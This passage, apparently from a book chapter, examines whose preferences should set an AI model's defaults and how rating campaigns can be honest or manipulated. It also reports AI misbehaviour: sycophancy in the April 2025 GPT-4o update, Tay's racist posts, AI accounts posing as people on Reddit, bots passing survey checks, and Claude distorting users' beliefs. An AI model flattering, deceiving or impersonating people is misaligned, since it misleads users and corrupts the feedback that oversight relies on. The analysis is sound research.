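Some of what the assistant does in one person's conversation affects people outside it. Suppose a political consultant asks it for a thousand messages, each written to play on one voter's fears. The voters who receive them may never have used the assistant, but a voter who objects is expressing a preference about their own treatment. Everyone else in the country also has to live under whoever wins. So the general public should have a say in whether the assistant helps persuade voters by default, and a poll of users would leave out many people who should have one. The same reasoning applies to what the assistant tells strangers about a named person, and to whether it explains how to build a weapon.

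So whether a preference is personal or external depends on whose life the assistant's answer changes, not on whose chat it appears in. Almost any default changes other people's lives a little. If an assistant gives millions of people the same account of a war, their neighbours will live among people who believe it. But if every such effect gave people a say, everyone would have a say over every answer, and a majority could once again decide what a lone reader may learn about sex or religion.

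A workable limit is to count objections only from people who can describe how they would lose out without mentioning their disapproval of the person who asked. The voter can do this easily, but Prude can't. Some cases will be hard. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) give the example of users who want an "anti-woke" model that argues back, while others favour a neutral one. They ask whether legitimate feedback has limits in such cases, but don't claim to know where the limits lie.

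### People who click and people who are asked

Once the company knows whose views it needs, it still has to hear from those people, and the thumbs buttons are a bad way to do it. People decide for themselves whether to click, and strong feelings make clicking more likely. Let p be the share of readers who are satisfied, u the chance that a satisfied reader rates the answer, and d the chance that a dissatisfied one does. Then:

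approval among ratings = p·u / (p·u + (1 − p)·d)

If 80% of readers are satisfied, but only 1% of them leave a rating while 10% of the dissatisfied do, the ratings will show about 29% approval. A million ratings gathered this way would still show about 29%. A random sample of 1,000 people who all answer would usually land within three points of the true 80%.

PRISM was an early attempt to recruit people and record who they were. Kirk and colleagues collected the data in November and December 2023, so its rankings of particular models are out of date, but few datasets show as clearly how the choice of people affects the result. The researchers recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the paid survey site Prolific. These included samples of about 300 people each from Britain and the United States that roughly matched the census on age, sex and ethnicity. Participants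 first described themselves and said what they wanted from an AI model, and 1,396 of them then talked with some of 21 models. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the numerical score.

People from different places preferred different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, one of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. People also asked about different topics, with older people asking more about elections and women more about gender. These differences in topic did not fully explain the disagreement, because people who asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers.

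Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when one group chooses for everybody. They drew groups of participants at random, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much other people liked the choice. Smaller groups picked worse models more often, and all-male groups tended to choose models that suited others less well. In the American sample, groups of 100 white participants picked models that scored better with the population as a whole than those picked by representative groups of 100, but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model in that sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others.

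PRISM compared its model rankings with those of Chatbot Arena, a public website where volunteers rate models. Under the same ranking method, OpenAI's GPT models did much worse in PRISM, and some open models did much better. The comparison can't show how much of this difference comes from self-selection among the raters, because the topics differed too. Arena's visitors asked more about coding and practical tasks, while PRISM encouraged people to raise controversial subjects.

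Recruited panels have their own faults. PRISM's participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them did online tasks for money. Their general statements about what a model should do also correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing particular answers, so a panel's votes on principles may not match how its members judge actual answers.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, had asked a panel to do this earlier in 2023, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 American adults voted on principles for an assistant and could propose their own. The organisers turned the most widely supported statements into a written "constitution", then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's own principles. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped. The model trained on the public's version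 showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well as the other on tests of language and mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable. It is weaker evidence about disputed questions, since the organisers looked for statements with broad agreement. One of the public's principles favoured answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, and both sides of the implant dispute could cite it.

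Later work, including OpenAI's 2025 panel, moved from general principles towards specific answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, helpfulness, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. All participants rated answers from the same pool, so differences in topic could not explain differences in rating. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than white participants did.

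The researchers then trained separate models on each group's ratings, using seven base models. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Emotional awareness scores were nearly five points higher when models were trained on ratings from liberal rather than conservative participants, or from white rather than Black participants. The choice of raters therefore had a modest effect on the models' behaviour. However, another AI model did the scoring, and its ratings of emotional awareness may reflect some groups' views more than others'.

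The study also gives a reason to be careful with quotas. Agreement within each group was low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so recruiting ten conservatives would not tell a company how conservatives in general see a joke. The company needs enough people from each group to see how they differ among themselves. The study's own sample had too few conservatives, older people and gender minorities.

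### Learning each person's preferences instead

If no model suits a majority, a company could stop looking for one. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled judgements serves an average user who doesn't exist. Few people match that average on everything. If the default follows a 60% majority on each of three unrelated matters, such as length, formality and technical detail, only 0.6³, or about 22% of people, get what they want on all three.

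As a remedy, Gârbacea proposes that the model learn from each user's history, corrections and stated wishes, within limits that are the same for everyone. She divides behaviour into three categories, each of which leaves some questions for people to decide together.

| Gârbacea's category | Her examples | What personal settings leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for personalisation | Tone, length, format, technical level | The starting point for someone the model knows nothing about |
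| Personal only with safeguards | Value-laden topics, vulnerable people | Which views a setting may reinforce, and how a user can see and reset it |
| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety, content that harms others | The limits themselves |

Her case for personalising style is strong, and doing so would remove many disputes. People hardly need to vote on whether answers should open with a summary if each of them can choose. She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and leaves nobody worse off. That is true only if people have no preferences about other people's answers, or if those preferences don't count. Prude is worse off by his own standards when Lewd gets a personal setting, so her argument depends on something like Dworkin's rule.

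She also addresses the main objections. One is that millions of differently behaving models would be hard to audit, but she replies that they can all share the same limits. Another is that a model that knows a person's values and weak points could manipulate that person, or slowly shift their wishes towards what suits the company. She accepts that this danger is serious, but adds that forcing everyone into the majority's preferences is also manipulation. This reply is weaker, because anyone can inspect a common default and complain about it publicly, whereas a user steered by a private one may have nothing to compare it with.

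Gârbacea suggests setting the limits through open deliberation and a process that people can contest, much as a legal system makes rules for citizens who disagree. Somebody must still decide who has standing to take part.

### Who has a say on implants

In the invented case, the child has the most at stake and can't take part. Personalisation doesn't remove this dispute, because parents who ask the assistant about implants have their own preferences about what they hear, but a setting that pleases them also shapes their child's choices. If the assistant guessed from chat histories which families would welcome a recommendation, two children with the same hearing loss could end up on different paths because of their parents' past chats.

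Someone has to speak for the child, and deaf adults who grew up with or without implants are probably the best people available. Zent and colleagues warn that using stand-ins can make it look as though people took part when they didn't. That risk applies here because today's adults had older devices and different schools. The company could reduce it by asking them only what they would have wanted their parents to hear in the first week.

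Deaf adults also have an interest of their own. If fewer children learn to sign, there will be fewer signers to talk to and less reason to keep sign-language schools open. They can describe this loss without disapproving of anybody, so their interest passes the test that Prude failed. But it depends on how other people bring up their children, and a parent could fairly object to an answer designed to keep a community's numbers up. The interest therefore justifies telling parents that the community exists and what it offers, but not giving Deaf adults a veto over the default.

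Some members of the parents' forum have a stronger claim to a vote than others. Parents who are still deciding on the operation have a preference about what they themselves are told. Those whose children had it years ago are voting on what other families should hear, so their vote has a weaker claim to count, though their experience is valuable evidence.

The random panel corrects two mistakes the company could make by relying on the ratings. After the campaign, the ratings showed about 9% approval for the balanced answer, which suggests that almost no one supported it, yet 38% of the panel wanted to keep it. The company might also have dismissed the campaign as a fringe, but the panel shows that most users share its aim. Of the panel's 1,000 members, 62% shared it, which is probably within about three points of the figure for all users.

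The panel also split in a way that the ratings don't show. Three-quarters of its 40 deaf members opposed the change, while 610 of the other 960 members, or about 64%, supported it. The deaf sample is small, but even allowing for chance, the share of deaf users who oppose the change is probably between about 60% and 90%.

An odd gap remains between the panel and the ordinary raters, 70% of whom gave the balanced answer a thumbs-up before the campaign began. Differences in who chose to click may have skewed that figure, and raters who liked the answer might still have preferred another. Most of the ordinary raters had also presumably asked about implants themselves, while a random panel of users will contain very few parents of a deaf child, perhaps none. So although the panel is the better sample of users, the raters may be closer to the people the answer is for.

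Before it changes the default, the company should therefore also recruit both parents who have recently faced the decision and deaf adults with and without implants. Until it has heard from them, the 62% mostly measures what people without a deaf child would like parents of deaf children to hear.

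## Telling an honest campaign from a manipulated one

Recruiting parents and deaf adults takes weeks, and meanwhile the company in the invented case has to decide what to do with the 6,000 thumbs-down ratings. Five questions can help it judge whether the campaign behind them was honest. Are the participants real? Is each person counted only once? Do they say what they think? Do the organisers work in the open? Does whoever reports the result describe it accurately?

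A campaign can pass four of these tests and fail the other, so the company has to check each separately. None of them is about whether people acted together, because a person acting alone can fake millions of opinions, and a group can coordinate closely without misleading anyone. Suppose a union of sign-language interpreters publicly asks its members to rate an answer. Each member reads it and gives one honest rating, and the union announces that 800 of its members dislike it.

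### Real people, each counted once

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster speeds. American agencies generally have to invite public comments before they change a rule, and the FCC received more than 22 million. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

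Broadband for America, an industry group that wanted net neutrality repealed, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments. The campaign hired marketing firms, which copied names and addresses they already held and claimed that these people had agreed to take part. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. On the other side, a 19-year-old in California, working alone, submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. Investigators could not trace another 1.6 million fake comments on the same side.

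Looking names up in a register catches invented ones, but many of the names the marketing firms gave the FCC would have passed because they belonged to real people. An agency also has to find out whether the named person sent the comment, which usually means asking them. Counting each person once would have cut the teenager's 7.7 million comments to one, if the FCC could tell that they all came from him.

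An AI company sees accounts, which only roughly correspond to people. One person may have separate accounts for home and work, while a family may share one. Whether repeat ratings from the same person are a problem also depends on how the company uses them. A parent who rates ten different answers about implants supplies ten pieces of evidence, but should count only once in a vote on the default. The company also cannot rely on a large number of ratings to outweigh a dishonest rater, because *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes can lastingly change a trained model for everyone.

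### What AI-run accounts change

Schneier (2021), in *AIs and Fake Comments*, pointed out that investigators caught the fake FCC comments because they were fairly crude. He warned that AI was making it possible to produce huge numbers of comments that seem genuine, and later evidence supports him.

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while posing as invented people, such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers had not told the forum's members, and they reported that no member had said they suspected AI wrote the comments.

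Online surveys have the same weakness. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published a test of an AI that answered surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless participants. He estimated that between 10 and 52 such responses, at about five cents each, would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US election. So a company that uses a panel to avoid fake raters also has to verify who the panel's members are, because an online recruitment firm may not have done so.

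Fake authorship may have affected American rulemaking again. The air-quality regulator for the Los Angeles area received more than 20,000 comments against a proposal to phase out gas appliances, and its board rejected the proposal in 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the campaign had used an AI-powered advocacy platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the named senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. Three denials are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 comments were false, but they are a reason for agencies to contact a sample of senders.

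In January 2026, researchers argued in the journal *Science* that swarms of AI agents could keep up lasting identities and adapt to the people they meet. They were warning about what such agents could do, and did not count how many were already at work. If they are right, varied wording will be much weaker evidence that messages have different authors, and months of ordinary activity will be much weaker evidence that a person is behind an account.

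A company shouldn't reject every comment that looks machine-written. A Deaf user whose first language is a signed one, for example, might well ask an assistant to put an objection into written English. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, allowed for this in a 2021 draft called *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*. The draft separated comments whose content comes from software from comments that carry the name of someone who did not submit them, and only the second kind necessarily misstates who is speaking.

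Proof of personhood would deal with the problem more directly. It shows that an account belongs to a distinct human being, ideally without showing which one. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could work. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have its credential. The person can then prove to a website that they hold a credential without giving their name. The website receives a code that stays the same for that person on that site but differs from the codes other sites receive. A company could go further and arrange a separate code for each question put to a vote, so that it could detect anyone voting twice on implants without being able to link a person's votes on different questions.

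The privacy risk arises mainly at the start, because the issuer needs a document or a physical measurement to check that the applicant is new. World, a project that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting such data there in March 2024, and Kenya's High Court ordered it in May 2025 to delete the data it had collected in Kenya. Even with a careful design, people have to trust that the issuer and the website will never combine their records. Someone who has asked an assistant about an abortion or an illness may reasonably refuse. People without identity papers may be unable to enrol, and those who do enrol can still sell their credential or let an AI agent vote with it.

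This drawback may be acceptable for an announced vote on a default that affects millions of people, as long as people have a choice of issuers. It is not acceptable for a thumbs-down button, because the company would lose feedback from its most cautious users, who may have the most sensitive questions.

### Saying what one thinks

Strategic reporting means giving a judgement you don't hold in order to move the result toward the one you want. A company can rarely detect it, because a real person with one account sends one rating, and nobody can see what that person believes. Philosophers and political scientists also disagree about whether it is wrong.

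The usual way of training AI on human judgements is mathematically related to a voting method proposed by the French mathematician Borda. When critics told him that voters could cheat his system, he replied, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." The political scientist William Riker argued that because voters might have manipulated any ballot, nobody can claim that its result expresses the will of the people.

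*In Praise of Manipulation* (Dowding and van Hees, 2006) defends strategic voters. Its first example is the 2000 US presidential election, when some people who preferred Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader couldn't win and they wanted to keep out George W. Bush. Dowding and van Hees call this sincere manipulation because these voters did want Gore to win, given the candidates who had a chance, much as a person who can't afford champagne sincerely chooses beer.

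They call manipulation insincere when people vote for one thing in order to bring about another. In a version of their example adapted to a shared model, four people decide whether an answer should stay as it is, get shorter or get longer. It stays as it is unless one of the changes gets more votes than any other option. Two people vote for longer and one for shorter. The fourth most wants no change and least wants a longer answer. If she votes honestly, "longer" wins with two votes. To prevent any change, she can vote for "shorter", which she doesn't want, so that the two changes tie and the answer stays as it is.

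Dowding and van Hees prove that voters never need such tricks under a voting rule if and only if the winning option still wins when some voters move it to the top of their rankings. Suppose a group can get some outcome by submitting a devious set of ballots. Under a rule with this property, its members could move that outcome to the top of those ballots and still get it, so they could have voted for it openly. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, has this property. The rule in the four-person example lacks it, because an option that nobody voted for wins if there is a tie.

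Satterthwaite, an economist, helped prove that nearly every voting rule gives somebody a reason to misreport their preferences. His other complaints were that strategic voting favours people who understand the system, wastes effort on finding out what others want and gives everyone a reason to hide their own preferences. Dowding and van Hees reply that the real problem is unequal information. They argue that the chance to vote strategically is good for democracy because it encourages citizens to learn how the system works and what their neighbours want. They also note that lying can help in a two-candidate race, where strategic voting is pointless. Supporters of the candidate who is behind can pretend to back the leader, so that the leader's voters think the race is won and stay at home.

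This defence suits elections better than ratings. Voters can look up how an election works, but users can't find out how much weight a company's training procedure gives a thumbs-down. People who do know would have an advantage that others could not match. Even in elections the advantage is uneven. In recent British elections, older voters were more strategic than younger voters, and richer voters more than poorer ones. Strategic ratings can also be dishonest when ratings serve as evidence. Someone who marks a true statement about surgical risks as false tells the company something they know to be untrue, whereas someone who votes for Gore doesn't assert that he is the best candidate.

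Numerical scores tempt people to exaggerate. Suppose a company averages scores from −10 to 10, nine people give an answer 4, and a tenth thinks it deserves 0. Her honest score would make the average 3.6, but a score of −10 would lower it to 2.6. She doesn't think the answer deserves −10, so giving that score is closer to the insincere vote in the four-person example than to a Nader supporter's vote for Gore. An aggregation rule that rewards agreement between opponents also tempts people to pose as opponents.

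The company should accept strategic voting when it announces a vote between options, but treat false answers to factual questions as manipulation. It can't directly tell whether people are sincere, but it can ask for their reasons. People can invent reasons too, but the company can check any factual claims they make without knowing whether they believe them.

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot on Twitter. Within a day users had got it to post racist messages and praise for Hitler. Microsoft took it offline, apologised, and blamed a coordinated attack by a small group of users. In some of the worst posts, Tay only repeated words at a user's request, so the episode is weaker evidence about learning from users than its fame suggests. The participants were mostly real people. Some probably believed what they wrote, while others only wanted to see what they could make Microsoft's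 product say. Coordination sped up the attack, but a single user could also have got Tay to repeat an insult, and Microsoft had left the bot open to this.

### Who is organising, and who is paying

The Broadband for America campaign also failed the test of openness. The Attorney General called it a "secret campaign", according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Arbel reports that the organisers hid the industry's involvement and wanted the FCC's chairman to be able to point to "widespread grassroots support". Even if every comment had come from a willing person, the FCC would still have wanted to know that internet providers were paying for the appeal. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, although the organisers had ignored warning signs.

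Some people have good reason to organise privately. Gay users in a country that punishes homosexuality can't safely publish a list of members, and employees may lose their jobs if they campaign under their own names. Under a fair test, organisers would disclose what they asked people to do and who paid for the campaign, but participants could stay anonymous. Openness doesn't rule out manipulation, because a forum's organisers can publicly tell members to rate answers they haven't read, or give them false information about what the assistant says.

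Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors settle many disputes through written discussion, requires more than openness. Under its guideline on canvassing, which means recruiting people to a discussion, editors may post a few neutral notices where people of all opinions will see them. They should not send mass messages, use slanted wording, make secret appeals or notify only one side. Editors also weigh arguments when they close a discussion, so many people repeating one argument should not win by numbers alone. Willison (2008), in *16th June 2008*, complained that the policy seemed designed to keep out subject experts in favour of people who enjoy Wikipedia's procedures. He had a point, since experts on an obscure subject often won't know about a discussion unless someone tells them.

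The parents' forum in the invented case would break Wikipedia's guideline, because it openly appealed to an audience that probably leaned one way. That would be acceptable in an election, where parties are expected to get their own supporters to the polls. The guideline makes sense for Wikipedia because its editors treat the people who join a discussion as representative of the whole community. An AI company has the same reason to worry about one-sided recruitment when it treats ratings as a sample of its users, but not when it has announced a vote to everyone.

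Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy, which covers Facebook, prohibits networks of inauthentic accounts or pages that the same people control to deceive the company or its users, or to avoid enforcement. When sophisticated operators use false identities, Meta calls it coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The company says it applies the policy regardless of content or ideology. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) lists penalties for other forms of deception, ranging from warnings and temporary restrictions to lower visibility and removal.

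Requiring fake accounts before calling a campaign manipulated protects ordinary politics. Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* quotes the researcher Shannon McGregor, who says that political campaigns routinely enlist supporters for coordinated efforts on social media. Facebook found that real people sometimes share posts without knowing that an influence operation wrote them, so a post's content can't show whether the person who posted it is part of the operation.

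Critics reply that the line is still blurred. In an article summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek calls coordination and authenticity "matters of degree" and predicts that people of all kinds will exploit the ambiguity. An article reproduced by the Social Science Research Council complains that platforms react differently each time supporters push a hashtag together, and sometimes don't react at all. These criticisms apply more to acting on coordination alone than to asking whether an account belongs to the person it names, a question that usually has an answer even if the platform can't find it. But a rule that depends on fake accounts still leaves a gap, because a company can secretly pay real people to post under their own names.

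### What the total stands for

A result can mislead even if every participant is real, honest and open, because the company may mistake the forum's ratings for the view of all users. Brigading depends on this mistake. The organisers are to blame if they claim to speak for everyone, but the company is to blame if they say only that they asked their own members.

The Integrity Institute, an organisation that works on the safety of online platforms, takes a stricter view. It defines review bombing as flooding a platform with comments or reviews by people who haven't bought the product or used the service, and classes it as coordinated inauthentic activity even when the reviewers are real people who organised themselves. The institute is right to condemn the practice, but the fault lies in pretending to have used the product, and a single person who reviews a restaurant they have never visited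 does that too. A hundred real customers who agree to review the same restaurant on the same day aren't pretending, though the site would mislead its readers if it presented their average rating as that of a typical week. Similarly, people who give a thumbs-down to an answer they haven't read falsely imply that they have.

*Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the final ACUS recommendation, explains that American law requires agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments. Since a thousand copies of one argument present the same matter, ACUS advises agencies to remove duplicates with software and to encourage people to sign one comment together. This reduces the harm that misleading totals can do. It also respects organised groups, because a single letter with a thousand genuine signatures shows both what the group thinks and how many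 people agree.

An AI company could offer the forum a similar channel, where it submits one statement with a list of confirmed supporters and a specific person must reply. That would work well for evidence and demands, but it wouldn't settle a dispute over values, because the agency or company still decides how much a thousand signatures should count.

### How detectors confuse politicians with propagandists

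A company that can't tell whether users are sincere or secretly sponsored may look for coordination instead, which leaves traces in its records. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested this approach on Twitter. They compared ten influence campaigns that Twitter had exposed as potentially state-backed with four legitimate groups: members of the US Congress, British members of parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of accounts. Together these had posted about 166 million tweets.

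For each group and day, the researchers drew six types of network of the group's accounts. Two accounts were linked if, for example, they posted the same text, hashtag or web address within a minute of each other, or if one retweeted the other at any time. The researchers took seven measurements of each network, such as the number of accounts and the average number of links per account. They then trained a standard machine-learning program on the resulting 42 numbers to tell campaigns from legitimate groups.

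Two measures describe how well it did. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of campaign activity it caught.

| What the program had to classify | Share of campaigns in the data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New activity by groups it had trained on, by week | 5 in 20 | 0.985 | 0.982 |
| Groups it had never seen, by day | 5 in 20 | 0.641 | 0.732 |
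| Groups it had never seen, by week | 5 in 20 | 0.602 | 0.877 |
| Groups it had never seen, by week | 2 in 20 | 0.283 | 0.715 |

The lower rows describe the situation of a company facing a new campaign. In the last row, about seven alarms in ten were false. Both weekly results for unseen groups imply that the program flagged roughly one in five legitimate cases. If a company used it to screen 1,000 groups, ten of them deceptive, with that error rate and the recall of 0.877, it would catch about nine of the ten and flag about 190 honest groups. Fewer than one alarm in twenty would be correct.

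Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the program most often misjudged legitimate groups. On each of three days, politicians were reacting to a shared event: members of Congress to the president's State of the Union address and, later that month, to his declaration of a national emergency, and British members of parliament to Remembrance Sunday. The researchers couldn't link the other seven days to any event. They advise against basing a yes-or-no verdict on coordination, because a platform that did so might suspend legitimate accounts.

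The study was limited because the researchers used an off-the-shelf program and only four legitimate groups, and could train the program only on campaigns that Twitter had already discovered. A better detector might make fewer mistakes, but campaigns differed so much in their tactics that learning to recognise some gave little help with others. Honest groups will also keep reacting to the same news, however much computing power a detector has. Later research by Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2021) on Britain's 2019 general election measured how strongly different communities coordinated instead of dividing them into coordinated and uncoordinated. This describes coordination better, but an analyst still can't tell from a high score whether anyone has deceived others.

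Signs of coordination are best used to decide what a person should investigate. If 500 accounts rate the same answer within a minute, the company should find out whether one person controls them, because they could also belong to students whose teacher set the task for several classes.

### The case for acting together on purpose

Some researchers think users ought to coordinate more. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) studies groups whose members change their own data in an agreed way to influence a system that learns from it. For example, drivers for the delivery company DoorDash urged each other to decline badly paid orders so that the company's software would offer more. A driver who declines alone just loses the order, but if enough drivers decline, the company can no longer get orders delivered at low pay.

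Hardt and colleagues combined mathematical theory with more than 2,000 training runs of a language model that sorted freelancers' CVs by skill. They concluded that very small groups can have substantial influence over what a system learns. In their theory, a group needs fewer members when few other people's data resemble the examples it targets. The same reasoning explains the parents' forum's influence in the invented case. Its members may be a tiny share of the assistant's users, but few people ask about cochlear implants, so 3,000 accounts outnumber the 900 ordinary ratings from the same three days.

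One argument for coordinated action by users is that platforms learn from people who have no say in how that learning happens. A single user has almost no effect and can't bargain, while the company can study everyone's behaviour at once and adjust its system to its own advantage. Acting together gives users some of the bargaining power that workers get from a union. The harm to others can also be small. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who added an underrated artist's song to their playlists at carefully chosen positions, and found that the song gained many recommendations while other songs kept most of theirs.

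The DoorDash drivers do well on the five tests. They are real people who each decline their own orders, they truly don't want the work at that price, and they organised on a forum that DoorDash could discover. Users who give dishonest ratings to steer a model do worse, even if their cause is good, because the company reads each rating as the user's opinion of the answer. Drivers also bargain mainly over their own pay, whereas people who change a shared model's default change the answers strangers get. The argument from bargaining power is therefore a good reason for users to organise and press the company, as the #keep4o campaign for GPT-4o did, but a weaker reason to alter the training data without telling anyone.

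### The accounts in the invented case

The company can start with the 1,200 accounts created in the week of the campaign. They gave 2,600 ratings, about 2.2 each, while the 3,000 established accounts gave about 1.1 each. That difference justifies a closer look but doesn't prove fraud, because a parent who had never used the assistant would have needed a new account to answer the forum's appeal. Established accounts can also be used for fraud, since people sell them and thieves take them over.

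What each account did provides better clues. A parent would probably have asked about implants and taken time to read the answer before rating it. Hundreds of accounts that signed up one after another, asked the same question and rated the answer within two seconds probably belong to one operator. The company should be careful with shared internet addresses, though, because many real people at a hospital or a school for deaf children may share one. It can ask doubtful accounts for a simple confirmation that a person is there, and leave those that don't reply out of any count without declaring them fake.

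It can then see how much the doubtful ratings matter. The next table adds the campaign's thumbs-down to the 900 ordinary ratings.

| Campaign ratings the company counts | Thumbs-down added | Approval of the balanced answer |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6,000 | 9% |
| One per account | 4,200 | 12% |
| One per established account | 3,000 | 16% |
| None | 0 | 70% |

Removing duplicates and every new account raises approval only from 9% to 16%. Most of the fall from 70% comes from established accounts, which the company has no particular reason to think are fake. If it only removed bots, it would still train the model on one forum's view as though it were everyone's.

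The forum's appeal was public, so the company can read it. If the forum asked parents to try the assistant and say what they thought, their ratings are probably sincere. If it told them to give a thumbs-down whatever the answer was, the ratings show only that they support the forum. But the appeal can't explain every new account. If the company finds that an implant manufacturer secretly paid for some of the accounts, it should discard their ratings and tell the forum, whose members may not have known about the payments.

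The company can then report accurately that about 3,000 established accounts rated the answer down after a parents' forum asked its members to rate it, and that up to 1,200 others did so for reasons the company hasn't yet confirmed. The company should reply to the forum's arguments and leave the forum's ratings out of any figure it presents as the opinion of ordinary readers.

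## Checking whether the system produced the preferences it learns from

Suppose the company has removed every fake account and set the forum's ratings aside. The remaining ratings come from real people who each rated once and meant it. These ratings can still be misleading, because the assistant may have influenced how people judge it. OpenAI released a model in April 2025 after the people who had tried it said they liked it. The model flattered its users.

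### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI prepared an update that combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them when it shouldn't.

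Before the update launched, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though their main concern was its tone and style. None of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

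OpenAI released the update to users over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. The new version complimented people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could tell from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

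OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so we can't tell from its account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. But the account leaves little doubt that sincere approval from users was the deciding factor in the launch. User feedback also helped to expose the fault within days, so the episode is a poor argument for ignoring users. Perhaps the wider public noticed what the test group had missed because people could compare answers. For example, someone who is told that their business plan is brilliant may stop believing it when a friend with a worse plan gets the same praise.

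OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It later added that testers' concerns could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

### Approval now and approval on reflection

Suppose a user shows the assistant an angry letter of resignation, and the assistant calls it brave. The user gives the answer a thumbs-up and sends the letter. A month later, out of work, they might give the same answer a thumbs-down. The first rating records immediate approval. Approval on reflection is the judgement a person reaches after seeing an answer's consequences and learning why the assistant gave it. That judgement can also mislead, since people sometimes regret a sensible decision that turned out badly, but it is based on more information.

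The difference matters for legitimacy because a company that changes a shared model "because users want it" is relying on users' judgement. If the assistant won their approval by flattering them, that approval partly reflects the assistant's own influence. The company may then train the next version on that approval, release it and collect more. People who never wanted flattery would have little reason to accept a default chosen this way.

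Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this problem in real ratings of Anthropic's Claude. They used an AI model to search more than 500,000 rated conversations for signs that Claude might be distorting a user's beliefs or making moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Conversations with moderate or severe signs received a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's words in ways that clashed with their own values, for instance by sending a message it had drafted. Many of these users said they regretted it. But ratings were above average when users had come to believe something false.

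A rating can therefore reveal a mistake only if the person has noticed it. The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer, and people who rate conversations aren't typical. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe problem, a risk of distorting someone's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

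An experiment can show more directly how approval changes with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for friendship, and assigned participants to them at random. In the first conversation, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. They rated both about equally helpful throughout. A company that asked only after the first conversation would have greatly overestimated how much people would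 keep enjoying the warmth.

### Training on simulated users

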